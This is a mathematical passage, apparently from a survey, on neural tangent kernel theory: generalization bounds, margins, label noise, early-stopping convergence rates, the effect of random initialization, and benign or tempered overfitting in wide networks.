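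Cao and Gu computed $\sqrt{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y/n}$ for a five-layer network that separates the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST. The values were small when most labels were correct and could exceed 1 when the labels were random. Cao and Gu conclude that the bound is informative on real data. But the computed quantity leaves out the factor $L=5$ and the logarithms, so the small values are not themselves bounds on the test error.

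The bound fails for very deep networks for another reason. In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) prove that the infinite-width kernel loses its information about the inputs as depth grows. This loss is exponentially fast in the depth for most choices of the starting variances. It is slow only at the edge of chaos, the boundary between variances that make all inputs look alike to the deep layers and variances that make even similar inputs look unrelated. Cao and Gu's initialisation lies on this boundary, where the kernel divided by the depth approaches one value $q$ for an input paired with itself and a smaller value $\lambda q$ for any two different inputs of the same length, regardless of the distance between them.

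With such a matrix, any set of labels that is half $+1$ and half $-1$ gives

$$y^\top\Theta^{-1}y=\frac{n}{Lq(1-\lambda)} .$$

The bound is then as large for true labels as for random ones, and more data does not reduce it. Hayou and colleagues saw the effect on MNIST, where training the linearised model worked at depth 3, and at depth 30 if the network started at the edge of chaos, but at depth 300 reached only the 10% accuracy of guessing. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent still trained the 300-layer network when it started at the edge of chaos.

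### Margins instead of eigenvalues

Much of the required width comes from fitting every label exactly, including the components along tiny eigenvalues. A classifier does not need to do that. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replace the smallest eigenvalue with a margin. They assume that an infinitely wide linearised network, in which no neuron's displacement exceeds length 1, can give every example an output of the correct sign and of size at least $\gamma$. Under this assumption, gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches a classification error of $\epsilon$ on new data with

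$$n\approx\frac1{\gamma^4\epsilon^2},\qquad m\approx\frac{\ln n+\ln^2(1/\epsilon)}{\gamma^8},$$

up to constants and, for $n$, logarithms. The network has two layers and trains only the input weights.

The required width hardly depends on the number of examples, but it grows steeply as the margin shrinks. With $\gamma=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, the explicit formula gives about $9\times10^{14}$ neurons, and a hundred times more data raises this by only 14%. The error bound is also far from useful at that sample size, because one of its terms equals 184. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about $5\times10^{10}$ examples.

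Like $y^\top H^{-1}y$, the margin $\gamma$ distinguishes easy problems from ones that can't be learned. With random labels, $\gamma$ is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9, so the required width grows at least like $n^4$ and the error bound grows with $n$. By contrast, if a hyperplane separates the data with margin $\gamma_0$, then $\gamma\ge\gamma_0/2$.

Ji and Telgarsky also analyse a problem with $d$ input coordinates, in which the label is the exclusive-or of two coordinates and the rest are random signs. The margin is at least $1/(60d)$. Stochastic gradient descent on the infinite-width model then needs about $d^2$ examples, up to logarithms, to reach a fixed accuracy, which matches a known lower bound for any classifier that uses this kernel. The number of examples is therefore sharp in its dependence on $d$, but the width has not been shown to be. At $d=100$ the factor $1/\gamma^8$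 in the width requirement is about $10^{30}$, whereas their proof that very narrow networks fail rules out only networks of one or two neurons.

### Noise in the labels

All of these bounds break down when the labels contain noise. The margin assumption cannot hold at all if the same input sometimes has label $+1$ and sometimes $-1$. For regression, write the labels as $y=f^*+\varepsilon$ with noise variance $\tau^2$. Averaged over the noise,

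$$\mathbb E\,y^\top H^{-1}y=f^{*\top}H^{-1}f^*+\tau^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1})$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $H$ average $\tfrac12$, so their reciprocals add up to at least $2n$. The noise therefore contributes at least $2\tau^2n$, and the leading term of the bound stays at about $2\tau$ or more regardless of the sample size. With noise of size 0.5 it is at least 1, which any predictor satisfies.

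That is the best case, in which all eigenvalues are equal. If the $j$-th eigenvalue of $H$ is about $n$ times that of the kernel, and the kernel's eigenvalues decay with exponent $b$, the noise term grows like $n^b$. For ReLU networks on the unit sphere, *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) gives $b=d/(d-1)$, so the leading term grows at least like $n^{1/(2(d-1))}$. In three dimensions, a hundred times more data makes the bound about three times larger. The network's error need not grow with the bound. The norm of the interpolant grows because it has to pass through every noisy label, but a bound that depends only on the norm does not measure how much harm the resulting wiggles do between the training points.

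One remedy is not to fit the labels exactly. The squared norm of the ridge predictor is $y^\top(H+n\lambda I)^{-1}H(H+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$. On average, the noise adds at most $\tau^2/(2n\lambda^2)$ to it, which is $\tau^2/2$ for every $n$ when $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. Because the predictor no longer fits the labels exactly, a bound must also account for its bias.

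Vakili and colleagues do this for targets in the RKHS, using the maximal information gain in place of $y^\top H^{-1}y$. The gain measures how much $n$ noisy observations can reveal about a random function whose covariance is the kernel. It does not depend on the labels, so noise in them cannot inflate it. Directions with tiny eigenvalues add almost nothing to it, though they dominate $y^\top H^{-1}y$.

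For ReLU networks, their error bound holds at all inputs on the sphere at once and shrinks like $n^{-1/(2d)}$, up to logarithms, for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Ignoring constants, the bound with a million examples is 0.1 in three dimensions and 0.5 in ten. The theorem assumes that the learner picks each training input to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, so it does not apply to a random sample. It also describes an infinitely wide network. Extending it to a finite network requires a bound on the difference between the two networks' predictions at every input, such as the uniform result of Lai and colleagues.

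## Carrying over convergence rates for training stopped early

A bound based on the norm of the interpolant stops improving when the labels are noisy, because the interpolant fits every noisy label. Gradient flow stopped early learns the components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and leaves most of the noise unfitted. For kernels whose eigenvalues decay as a power law, statisticians know how fast this method's excess risk falls with the sample size, and several theorems extend this rate to networks.

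### The best time to stop

Let the kernel's eigenvalues $\mu_j$ shrink like $j^{-b}$, and let the target have smoothness exactly $s$. With enough data, gradient flow run until time $t$ recovers a fraction of about $1-e^{-\mu_jt}$ of the target's component along the $j$-th eigenfunction. It has learned most of each component with $\mu_j>1/t$, of which there are about $t^{1/b}$, and little of the others. This leaves two errors:

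- The bias is the part of the target that the flow has not learned. The sum $\sum_jc_j^2/\mu_j^{\,s}$ is finite and the missing components have $\mu_j<1/t$, so their total squared size is at most of order $t^{-s}$.
- The variance comes from the noise. Each learned component picks up about $\tau^2/n$ of it, which adds up to about $\tau^2t^{1/b}/n$.

With a stopping time $t=n^\theta$, the excess risk is therefore of order

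$$n^{-s\theta}+n^{-(1-\theta/b)} .$$

Li and colleagues state this formula as both an upper and a lower bound for every $\theta$ between 0 and $b$. The formula also requires every function of smoothness above $1/b$ to be bounded, which is true for many standard kernels. When $\theta$ is $b$ or larger, the flow has fitted practically all of the noise, and the formula no longer applies.

Longer training lowers the bias and raises the variance. The sum is smallest when the two exponents are equal, at

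$$t=n^{\,b/(sb+1)},\qquad\text{where the excess risk is of order}\quad n^{-sb/(sb+1)} .$$

If we set $b=2$, $s=1$, $n=1{,}000$ and the noise size to 1, and ignore constants, the best stopping time is $t=100$. By then the flow has learned about ten components, and the bias and variance are both 0.01. At $t=10$ the bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.003. At $t=10{,}000$ the bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.1. Stopping a hundred times too late therefore gives about the same total error here as stopping ten times too early.

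The rate $n^{-sb/(sb+1)}$ is minimax, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for all targets of smoothness $s$ and bounded norm. But Li and colleagues point out that a method whose features suit a particular target may learn that target much faster.

Ridge regression matches the rate of gradient flow only up to $s=2$. For smoother targets, its rate stays at $n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$ however well the penalty is tuned, while the rate of gradient flow keeps improving. With $b=2$ and $s=4$, the rates are $n^{-4/5}$ for ridge regression and $n^{-8/9}$ for gradient flow. A rate proved for ridge regression may therefore be slower than the rate a network trained by gradient descent can reach.

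### What the smoothness assumption costs in high dimension

For a ReLU network on a $d$-dimensional domain, the tangent kernel has $b=(d+1)/d$. If $d=3$ and the target lies in the kernel's RKHS, then $b=4/3$ and $s=1$, so the rate is $n^{-4/7}$. At this rate, halving the error takes about 3.4 times as much data.

With $s=1$ the exponent is $(d+1)/(2d+1)$, which never falls below one half, so high dimension seems to do little harm. But $s=1$ is a much stronger assumption in high dimension. Li and colleagues work out the rate for Sobolev spaces, which contain the functions with a given number of square-integrable derivatives. If a kernel's RKHS contains the functions with $r_0$ derivatives, then $b=2r_0/d$, and a target with $r$ derivatives has smoothness $s=r/r_0$. The rate is then

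$$n^{-2r/(2r+d)},$$

which doesn't depend on $r_0$. The decay of the ReLU kernel corresponds to $r_0=(d+1)/2$. The number of derivatives that a target needs to lie in the RKHS therefore grows in proportion to the dimension.

| Dimension $d$ | $b$ | Derivatives needed for $s=1$ | Rate exponent with $s=1$ | Rate exponent with two derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
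| 10 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Halving the error for a target with two derivatives takes about 11 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 67 million times as much in a hundred dimensions.

*Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2021) gives a concrete version of the same condition. On the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the RKHS of a two-layer network's tangent kernel contains the even functions whose derivatives up to order $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ are bounded.

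### Theorems for ReLU networks

Lai and colleagues transfer the rate to two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs. They prove that $b=2$ for the tangent kernel on the unit interval, so the best stopping time for a target in the RKHS is of order $n^{2/3}$. Their uniform bound on the gap then shows that the excess risks of the network and of kernel gradient flow differ by at most any chosen $\varepsilon$, at all times. Choosing $\varepsilon$ below $n^{-2/3}$ gives the result. A sufficiently wide network that stops at a time proportional to $n^{2/3}$ has excess risk at most

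$$C\,n^{-2/3}\log^2(6/\delta)$$

with probability close to $1-\delta$. Lai and colleagues note that most earlier work took the convergence of the network's excess risk to the kernel's for granted.

Because the required width depends on the training inputs, the theorem does not cover a fixed architecture trained on more data. For every sample size, some width achieves the rate, but the theorem does not bound how fast that width grows with the sample size.

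For networks with more layers, *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* combines its uniform bound on the gap with the same kind of regression theorem. Yang and Li (2024), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, list its assumptions as inputs with light (sub-Gaussian) tails and a bounded target of smoothness $s>1/(d+1)$. With $b=(d+1)/d$, the rate is

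$$n^{-s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)}$$

up to logarithms. The theorem thus covers targets far outside the RKHS, such as $s=0.2$ in ten dimensions, though the rate there is only about $n^{-0.18}$.

Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before, follow the same pattern. *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (Lai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) assumes inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The sphere has dimension $d-1$, so the formula for $b$ becomes $d/(d-1)$. Counting eigenfunctions gives the same exponent. The kernel has one distinct eigenvalue of order $k^{-d}$ for each frequency $k$, shared by about $k^{d-2}$ eigenfunctions. About $k^{d-1}$ eigenfunctions have frequency at most $k$, so the $j$-th eigenvalue is of order $j^{-d/(d-1)}$. Stopping at a time proportional to $n^{d/(2d-1)}$ gives the rate $n^{-d/(2d-1)}$, which is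 $n^{-3/5}$ for $d=3$.

Their theorem needs a width $m$ that is polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue, but the polynomial is not explicit. The bound on the kernel's deviation from its limit shrinks only as $m^{-1/12}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would take about $10^{24}$ neurons per layer.

Residual networks of every fixed depth have the same exponent $b$ as a two-layer network on the sphere. Depth and residual connections therefore change only the constants in these bounds, so the theorems cannot explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones in practice.

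The formula for gradient flow is also a lower bound, so the error inequality, applied in reverse, bounds the network's error from below. For a target of smoothness exactly $s$, a wide enough, lazily trained network cannot beat the rate $n^{-sb/(sb+1)}$ by stopping at some other power of $n$. It would have to change its kernel to do better.

### Finding the stopping time from the data

The best stopping time depends on $s$, which is unknown in advance, so people commonly monitor the error on held-out examples and stop when it is lowest. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári remark that this would add only a constant factor to their bound. For the bound to carry over to the network, the gap must be small at the stopping time chosen this way. The uniform result of Lai and colleagues covers all times at once, so it applies directly. A theorem for one fixed time also works if one chooses, say, ten candidate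 times beforehand and makes the failure probability at each of them ten times smaller.

Yang and Li instead compute the stopping time from the kernel matrix. Let $\hat\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Rearranged, their rule is to stop just before

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min(1,\,t\hat\lambda_i)\;>\;\frac1t .$$

The sum counts the directions that the flow has learned by time $t$, so the left side estimates the variance. The right side has the same order as the bias for a target in the RKHS. The rule balances the two without requiring $b$, but it does require the noise variance $\tau^2$ and assumes $s=1$ for the kernel in use.

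Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's stopping rule requires knowing the smoothness $s$, but not the noise variance or the eigenvalues. For a target with $s>1$, they stop after about $n^{1/(s+2)}$ steps, which is at most about $n^{1/3}$. This is earlier than the best time, which weakens the bound. One of its two terms is of order $n^{-(s-1)/(s+2)}$. For $s=2$ this is $n^{-1/4}$, whereas the formula for gradient flow gives $n^{-2/3}$ or faster.

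Most of their proof does not use the kernel. They divide the input space into small cells and show that the trained network changes little within each one, as in the analysis of nearest-neighbour prediction. Without label noise, this is enough to prove the minimax rate $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ for every Lipschitz target, meaning one whose slope is bounded, without assuming that it lies near an RKHS. Early stopping is then unnecessary. With noise, they need a kernel argument to control the variance, and the target must lie in the RKHS as well as be Lipschitz. In ten dimensions, the RKHS condition requires about five derivatives, whereas the noise-free theorem requires one.

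### Changing the kernel for smoother targets

For smooth targets, Yang and Li change the training algorithm so that the network follows a different kernel. An ordinary gradient step moves the weights by $J^\top$ times the training errors, which changes the outputs through the kernel matrix $JJ^\top$. If one multiplies the step by a fixed matrix $M$, the outputs change through $JMJ^\top$ instead. Yang and Li build $M$ from $N$ additional unlabelled inputs. The new kernel has the same eigenfunctions as the old one, but its eigenvalues are $\mu_j^{\,q}$ for a chosen power $q\ge3$. A target with smoothness $q$ relative to the old kernel lies in the RKHS of the new one, and the rate is

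$$n^{-qb/(qb+1)} .$$

This rate and the slower rate $n^{-b/(b+1)}$ for the ordinary RKHS apply to different sets of targets, so they are not directly comparable. Plain gradient flow does not saturate, so it already achieves the same exponent for a target of smoothness $s=q$. Yang and Li acknowledge this, and for the same targets their rate improves on that of plain gradient descent only by removing a logarithmic factor.

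The theorem requires a width of order $n^{12.5\,qb/(qb+1)}d^{5/2}$ and a number $N$ of unlabelled inputs of order $n^{4qb/(qb+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. On the sphere in five dimensions, with $q=3$ and 1,000 labelled examples, this means about $2\times10^{31}$ neurons and 3 billion unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants.

*Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (Yang and Li, 2026) later puts a similar reweighting into the network itself. A fixed matrix, called channel attention, mixes the neurons' activations before the output, and gradient descent trains both layers together. The power $q$ is now at least 5, and the inputs may follow any distribution on the sphere without point masses. Kernel gradient descent reaches the same rate on the same targets, so the new result is that a finite network keeps that rate when both layers are trained.

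The output weights in this network start at zero, which makes the initial output zero without mirroring. But the gradient with respect to the input weights is then also zero, so only the output weights contribute to the initial kernel. This part of the kernel is smoother than the full tangent kernel, with $b=(d+3)/d$ instead of $(d+1)/d$. The exponent $(d+3)/d$ also determines how much harm an ordinary random start does.

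### A rate with an explicit width

Zhou and colleagues give a rate for deep networks whose width one can calculate. They write the smoothness as $\beta=s/2$ and assume that the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues above a threshold $\lambda$, is at most of order $\lambda^{-\gamma}$. Their rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$. If the eigenvalues decay like $j^{-b}$, then $\gamma=1/b$ and the rate is again $n^{-sb/(sb+1)}$.

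The theorem requires $2\beta+\gamma>1$. Training lasts for a time $\eta T$ of order $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, so this condition keeps the stopping time below $n$, up to constants, where the bound on the gap holds. With the decay of the ReLU kernel, the condition would become $s>1/(d+1)$, as in the theorem for multilayer ReLU networks. But Zhou and colleagues assume a smooth activation, so the ReLU value of $b$ does not apply to their network. The safe choice is $\gamma=1$, which every bounded kernel satisfies.

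The width follows from their bound on the squared gap, which is of order $d(\eta T)^4/m$. Suppose the target lies in the RKHS, so that $\beta=\tfrac12$, and take $\gamma=1$. The stopping time is $\sqrt n$ and the squared gap is of order $dn^2/m$. For it to be no larger than the kernel's excess risk of $n^{-1/2}$, the network needs

$$m\gtrsim d\,n^{5/2}$$

neurons in each hidden layer. For $n=1{,}000$ that is about $3\times10^7\times d$, before constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions each layer would have about $3\times10^8$ neurons, and the weight matrix between two such layers would have $10^{17}$ entries. Ten times as much data would require about 316 times as many neurons.

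The table shows the effect of smoothness for $\gamma=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, again without constants.

| Smoothness $s$ | Stopping time | Excess risk | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $n^{2/3}=100$ | $n^{-1/3}=0.1$ | $d\,n^3=10^9d$ |
| 1 | $n^{1/2}\approx32$ | $n^{-1/2}\approx0.03$ | $d\,n^{5/2}\approx3\times10^7d$ |
| 2 | $n^{1/3}=10$ | $n^{-2/3}=0.01$ | $d\,n^2=10^6d$ |

A smoother target needs a narrower network, even though the gap has to be smaller, because training stops sooner.

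These widths are only illustrative, because the theorem doesn't apply at 1,000 examples. For $\beta=\tfrac12$, $\gamma=1$ and a failure probability of 5%, it requires about $4\times10^8$ examples, and the corresponding width is about $3\times10^{21}\times d$. The required number of examples grows as $2\beta+\gamma$ approaches 1. The constants in the width and the error bound grow exponentially with the number of layers.

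Zhou and colleagues mirror only the last hidden layer, so the smoothness $\beta$ in their theorem is relative to that layer's kernel. A target that is smooth relative to the full tangent kernel may be less smooth relative to the last hidden layer's kernel.

Stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rate if the step size shrinks as the sample size grows. For $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=1$, it takes about $n$ steps of size $n^{-1/2}$ and needs a width of $d\,n^3$. With 1,000 examples, it uses about 1,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 32,000 for full gradient descent, but needs a network 30 times wider.

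Proofs for networks with one hidden layer can require much less width. Zhou and colleagues list a result by Nguyen and Mücke for gradient descent on such networks with smooth activations, which gives the same rate with a width of order $d^5\sqrt n$ in the case above. In ten dimensions with 1,000 examples, this is about 3 million neurons, a hundredth of the width for the deep network. The required width is smaller than the deep network's only while $d$ is below $\sqrt n$.

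The difference arises partly from the choice of kernel. The proofs for shallow networks apply regression theory to the random kernel of the finite network and only have to bound its effective dimension. This is possible because the neurons of a shallow network are independent at initialisation. In a deep network the gradients depend on one another across layers, so Zhou and colleagues compare the network directly with the infinite-width kernel, and this approximation has to be accurate at all pairs of inputs.

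### The cost of a random starting output

All of these network theorems except Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's assume that the untrained network outputs zero. With ordinary random weights, an untrained network of any width outputs a random function $f_0$. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* calculates how much this worsens the convergence rate.

Write $g_t=f_t-f_0$ for the change that training has made. Substituting this into the equation for kernel gradient flow gives

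$$\frac{d}{dt}g_t(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nk(x,x_i)\big(g_t(x_i)-(y_i-f_0(x_i))\big),\qquad g_0=0 .$$

So $g_t$ is ordinary kernel gradient flow started from zero and trained on the labels $y_i-f_0(x_i)$, whose regression function is $f^*-f_0$. The error of $g_t$ in learning $f^*-f_0$ equals the error of $f_t$ in learning $f^*$. Starting from a random $f_0$ therefore has the same effect as subtracting $f_0$ from the target, and even if $f^*$ is very smooth, $f^*-f_0$ is only as smooth as $f_0$.

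How smooth is $f_0$? In a wide network it is close to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance is the kernel contributed by the output weights, whose eigenvalues decay like $j^{-(d+3)/d}$. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere, this kernel and the tangent kernel have the same eigenfunctions, and the mean squared coefficient of $f_0$ along the $j$-th one is of order $j^{-(d+3)/d}$. The function $f_0$ has smoothness $s$ relative to the tangent kernel if

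$$\sum_j j^{-(d+3)/d}\,j^{\,s(d+1)/d}$$

is finite, which requires $s<3/(d+1)$. The paper proves for more general domains that $f_0$ has every smoothness below $3/(d+1)$ with probability 1, and that value or any larger one with probability 0. In one dimension the limit is 1.5, so the random function lies in the RKHS. From two dimensions upwards it lies outside.

Inserting $s=3/(d+1)$ and $b=(d+1)/d$ into the rate gives $sb=3/d$, and hence

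$$n^{-3/(d+3)}$$

however smooth the target is. The upper bound in the paper comes arbitrarily close to this exponent for a sufficiently wide ReLU network stopped at a suitable time. If the target is itself rougher than $f_0$, its own smoothness determines the rate and the random start does not change the exponent.

The table compares how much more data it takes to halve the error for a target with $s=1$.

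| Dimension $d$ | Smoothness of $f_0$ | Zero start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.8 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.03 | 4.0 times | $2\times10^{10}$ times |

For noisy labels and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, the paper proves a matching lower bound of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ for every stopping time that tends to infinity with $n$, so no such stopping rule can give a faster rate.

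The remedy is to remove $f_0$, either by mirrored initialisation or by subtracting the initial output throughout training. Mirroring a complete copy of the network leaves the regression theorem unchanged but doubles the number of weights. Subtracting the initial output is equivalent to adding $f_0(x_i)$ to each label, training as usual, and subtracting $f_0(x)$ from every prediction, which requires keeping a copy of the untrained network. Subtracting $f_0$ only from the final predictions would not help, because the change learned in training would still have been fitted to the labels minus $f_0(x_i)$.

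Shrinking the starting output is a partial remedy. Dividing it by $\omega$ divides the bias it causes by $\omega^2$ and, after adjusting the stopping time, divides the error by about $\omega^{2/(sb+1)}$. In ten dimensions, a starting output one tenth as large reduces this error about 35-fold. The exponent in the convergence rate stays the same, so the slow rate returns once there are enough data.

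Experiments in the same paper compare the two kinds of initialisation on a smooth artificial target in 5 and 10 dimensions. The networks had $20n$ neurons and trained for $10n$ epochs, and each reported error is the lowest over all epochs, averaged over 20 trials. On logarithmic axes the errors fell roughly along straight lines as the sample size grew, more steeply with mirrored initialisation. This agrees with the theory, although the sample sizes covered only a narrow range because larger samples need wider networks. Since each error is the lowest over all epochs, a poor choice of stopping time cannot explain the difference.

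*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* concludes more broadly that kernel theory may not fully explain how well real networks perform. Practical networks usually start from ordinary random weights and do well on high-dimensional data, which they could not do if they followed this theory. The starting function would not matter if the targets were rough enough, so the paper estimates the smoothness of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) relative to a two-layer network's tangent kernel. All three sets of labels are far smoother than the random starting function, whose smoothness is 0.004 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 0.001 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Kernel theory therefore predicts that random initialisation should badly harm learning on these datasets.

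The inference is reasonable, but the rate alone is weak evidence for it. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ is 0.99, so the formula predicts almost no improvement and the actual error depends on its hidden constants. Rates for a fixed dimension describe the error as $n$ grows without limit, and no image dataset is nearly large enough for that limit to apply.

Even without the random start, the theory would predict slow learning on these datasets. One of the estimated smoothness values is 0.09, and $b$ is almost exactly 1 in such high dimensions. With these values, a network that starts from zero would have a rate of about $n^{-0.083}$, so halving its error would take more than 4,000 times as much data.

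## Carrying over results on fitting noisy data exactly

Early stopping prevents the predictor from fitting most of the noise, but practitioners often train wide networks until they fit every label, including the noisy ones. The kernel counterpart of such a network is the minimum-norm interpolant. Its norm grows quickly when the labels are noisy, which makes norm-based bounds useless, so sharper results describe how much the fitted noise increases the error between the training points.

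Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by the limit of the excess risk as the amount of training data goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is a positive constant, and catastrophic if it is infinite.

### How a linear model can hide noise

Linear regression with many weak features is the easiest case to follow. Take $n=100$ examples, one strong feature with mean square 1, and 10,000 weak features with mean square 0.001, all independent with mean zero. The strong feature contributes $vv^\top$ to the kernel matrix, where $v$ lists its values on the training inputs. The weak features together contribute about 10 to each diagonal entry, while their contributions to the off-diagonal entries mostly cancel. The eigenvalues of the weak part lie between about 8 and 12, so

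$$K\approx vv^\top+10\,I .$$

Ridge regression adds $n\lambda I$ to the kernel matrix. The interpolant therefore fits the strong feature much as ridge regression with $\lambda=0.1$ would, even without an explicit penalty.

The interpolant is the sum of a simple part, which uses the strong feature, and a spiky part, which uses the weak ones. The simple part's weight on the strong feature is $100/110$ of the true weight, and the resulting error is less than 1% of the signal's mean square. At each training input, the spiky part equals the difference between the label and the simple part. The weak features' contributions add up there, making the spiky part about as large as the noise, $\tau$. At a new input, the weak features take unrelated values, and the spiky part's root-mean-square size is only $0.1\tau$. The noise adds about $0.008\tau^2$ to the excess risk through the simple part and $0.010\tau^2$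 through the spiky part.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove a general version. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance, which are also the eigenvalues of the kernel. The theorem uses two effective ranks:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{j>k}\mu_j}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{j>k}\mu_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j>k}\mu_j^2}.$$

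Both count the directions after the $k$-th, giving less weight to the weaker ones. If $p$ equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks equal $p$. Now let $k$ be the smallest number for which $r_k\ge cn$, where $c$ is a constant. From there on, the remaining directions are numerous enough to act like a ridge penalty. Up to constants, the noise then contributes

$$\tau^2\left(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\right)$$

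to the excess risk. The term $k/n$ is the usual cost of estimating $k$ weights from $n$ examples, and $n/R_k$ is the mean square of the spiky part on new inputs, in units of $\tau^2$. In the example $k=1$ and $R_1=10{,}000$, so each term is 0.01 and the total is $0.02\tau^2$.

The same expression is a lower bound on the average excess risk, so a better proof could not remove either term. If $k$ is not small compared with $n$, the noise adds at least a constant multiple of $\tau^2$ to the excess risk. This happens, for instance, when there are as many equally strong features as examples, because there are no extra features to spread the noise over.

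The fit must also preserve the signal. If the weak features in the example had mean square 0.1 instead of 0.001, they would add about 1,000 to the diagonal, and the simple part would keep only 9% of the signal. The theorem's bound on the bias is therefore small only if the sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, is small compared with $n$.

### Eigenvalues that decay like a power

For ReLU networks in a fixed input dimension, the $j$-th eigenvalue of the tangent kernel shrinks like $j^{-b}$ with $b>1$. The eigenvalues after the $k$-th then sum to about $k^{1-b}/(b-1)$, and dividing by the next eigenvalue gives $r_k\approx k/(b-1)$. This reaches $cn$ only when $k$ is proportional to $n$, so $k/n$ does not go to zero as $n$ grows, and the linear theorem rules out benign overfitting.

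Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that the exception is narrow for a fixed infinite sequence of eigenvalues. If $\mu_j=j^{-a}\ln^{-\beta}(j+1)$, overfitting is benign exactly when $a=1$ and $\beta>1$, so the eigenvalues must decay only just fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then, the noise terms can shrink slowly. With $\beta=2$, both are of order $1/\ln n$, which is still about 0.07 at a million examples.

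Far more eigenvalue sequences allow benign overfitting when the number of features $p$ is finite but grows faster than the number of examples $n$. Exponentially decaying eigenvalues do not allow it on their own, but they do after one adds a small constant to each of the $p$ eigenvalues. The sum of these constants must be small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small.

A wide network's linearised model also has a finite and very large number of features, but Bartlett, Long and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover the tangent kernel. The theorem assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent random variables, whereas all $m(d+1)$ gradients of a network at an input are functions of the same $d$ numbers. The algebra still applies. Whenever the weak part of a kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, the interpolant behaves like ridge regression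 plus spikes. That condition needs a separate proof for each kernel and input distribution.

### Tempered overfitting in a fixed dimension

For power-law eigenvalues, Mallinar and colleagues calculate how much harm the noise does. They start from a formula for the average test error of kernel regression that physicists and statisticians derived by non-rigorous methods. It treats the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables. Without a ridge penalty, the predictor learns a share

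$$L_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa}$$

of the target's $j$-th component, where $\kappa$ is the number for which the shares add up to $n$. As $n$ grows, the test error, which includes the noise in the new label, approaches

$$\tau^2\,\frac{n}{n-\sum_jL_j^2}.$$

For $\mu_j=j^{-b}$, replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives $\sum_jL_j^2=(1-1/b)\,n$, so the test error tends to $b\tau^2$ and the excess risk to $(b-1)\tau^2$.

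With $b=(d+1)/d$, the value for ReLU tangent kernels, the limiting excess risk is $\tau^2/d$. This equals the full noise variance for $d=1$, a third of it for $d=3$ and 1% of it for $d=100$. If the inputs lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the sphere's dimension, $d-1$, replaces $d$, and the excess risk is $\tau^2/(d-1)$.

Mallinar and colleagues tested the formula on kernels built to have random Gaussian eigenfunctions and exponents $b$ of 1.5, 2 and 4. The test error approached $b\tau^2$ as $n$ grew to about 1,000. Real kernels do not have Gaussian eigenfunctions, so the constant can be wrong for them. In one dimension the Laplace kernel has $b=2$, so the formula predicts an excess risk of $\tau^2$. But as the training points get closer together, the interpolant for this kernel approaches straight lines between neighbouring labels. At a fraction $u$ of the way from one point to the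 next, the noise in the predictor has variance $((1-u)^2+u^2)\tau^2$, which averages to $\tfrac23\tau^2$ over $u$. The formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting, but its value for the excess risk is 50% too high.

Whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic also depends on the activation function. Overfitting is catastrophic when the kernel's eigenvalues decay faster than any power, as those of the Gaussian kernel do. Almost any kernel on the sphere is the tangent kernel of some activation function, so a tempered result for ReLU networks need not hold for networks with a smooth activation.

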